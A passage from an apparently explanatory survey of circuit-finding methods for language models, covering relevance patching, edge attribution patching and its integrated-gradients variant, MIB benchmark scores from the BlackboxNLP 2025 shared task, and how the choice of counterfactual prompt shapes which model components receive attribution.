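Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which process each token separately, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. In a separate search for circuits in the small model Pythia-70M, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps and needed only one backward pass.

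RelP doesn't fix saturated attention, because its rules treat attention weights as constants. A key or query that affects the output only through those weights therefore gets a score of exactly zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on layer outputs and the running sum that connects the layers, not on keys and queries. They attribute the improvement mainly to less noisy coefficients, which is a different benefit from escaping a flat region.

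### Benchmarks for finding circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks. It replaces all activations outside a circuit with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and computes two scores. CPR averages the preference that remains, so higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer. CMD averages the distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better.

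*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on hidden test questions. The table gives CPR for the task of identifying who receives an object and for multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Recipient, GPT-2 | Recipient, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Activation patching of edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
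| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The hybrid ensemble averages three versions of EAP with a method that learns which edges to remove. EAP-IG beats EAP on CPR in all 11 combinations of task and model, but on CMD it is better in four, equal in four and worse in three. Averaging gradients therefore helps to find parts that support the right answer, but does not reliably help to find parts that reproduce the model's whole behaviour.

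Activation patching is not always the best either, although the other methods were designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it takes more compute, and that testing edges one at a time can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing many at once.

In a model trained to contain a known circuit, EAP's ranking of edges scored 0.73 and EAP-IG's scored 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations scored 0.81. This is only one artificial model, but it is the only case where the right answer was known.

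Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieves the best results on the benchmark. They used the benchmark's public questions, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

### The question in the second prompt

The choice of replacement affects these rankings, as it did for images. EAP had a lower CMD in all 11 combinations when it used activations from the second prompt instead of average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also substitutes activations from the second prompt. They add that the second prompt largely defines the task.

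Take the prompt "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Different second prompts isolate different parts of that answer:

| Change in the second prompt | What the comparison explains |
|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | Why the answer is Mary and not John |
| The second "John" becomes "Sally" | What the repetition of "John" contributes |
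| "Mary" becomes "Anna" | Why the answer is Mary and not Anna |

In the first two comparisons, the activations at the first "Mary" are the same in both prompts, because the model processes text from left to right and the prompts differ only later. Since their difference is zero, patching them has no effect and attribution patching gives them no score. Input features that match a reference input get no score for the same reason. The answer "Mary" still depends on those activations, which the third comparison can reveal.

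*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG both require a second prompt that matches the original token by token, which is easy to write for a fixed sentence pattern but hard for free-form text. Kramár and colleagues tried an unrelated pair of text passages and found attribution patching only somewhat less effective at locating the parts of the model with large effects. But unrelated passages differ in so many ways that we can infer little about what a part does from its large effect.

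The Barcelona and Beijing prompts both ask for a country. Parts of the model that depend only on this request may have the same activations on both prompts and get a score of zero, even if the model could not answer "Spain" without them. To find those parts, the second prompt should keep Barcelona but ask for something else, such as the language.
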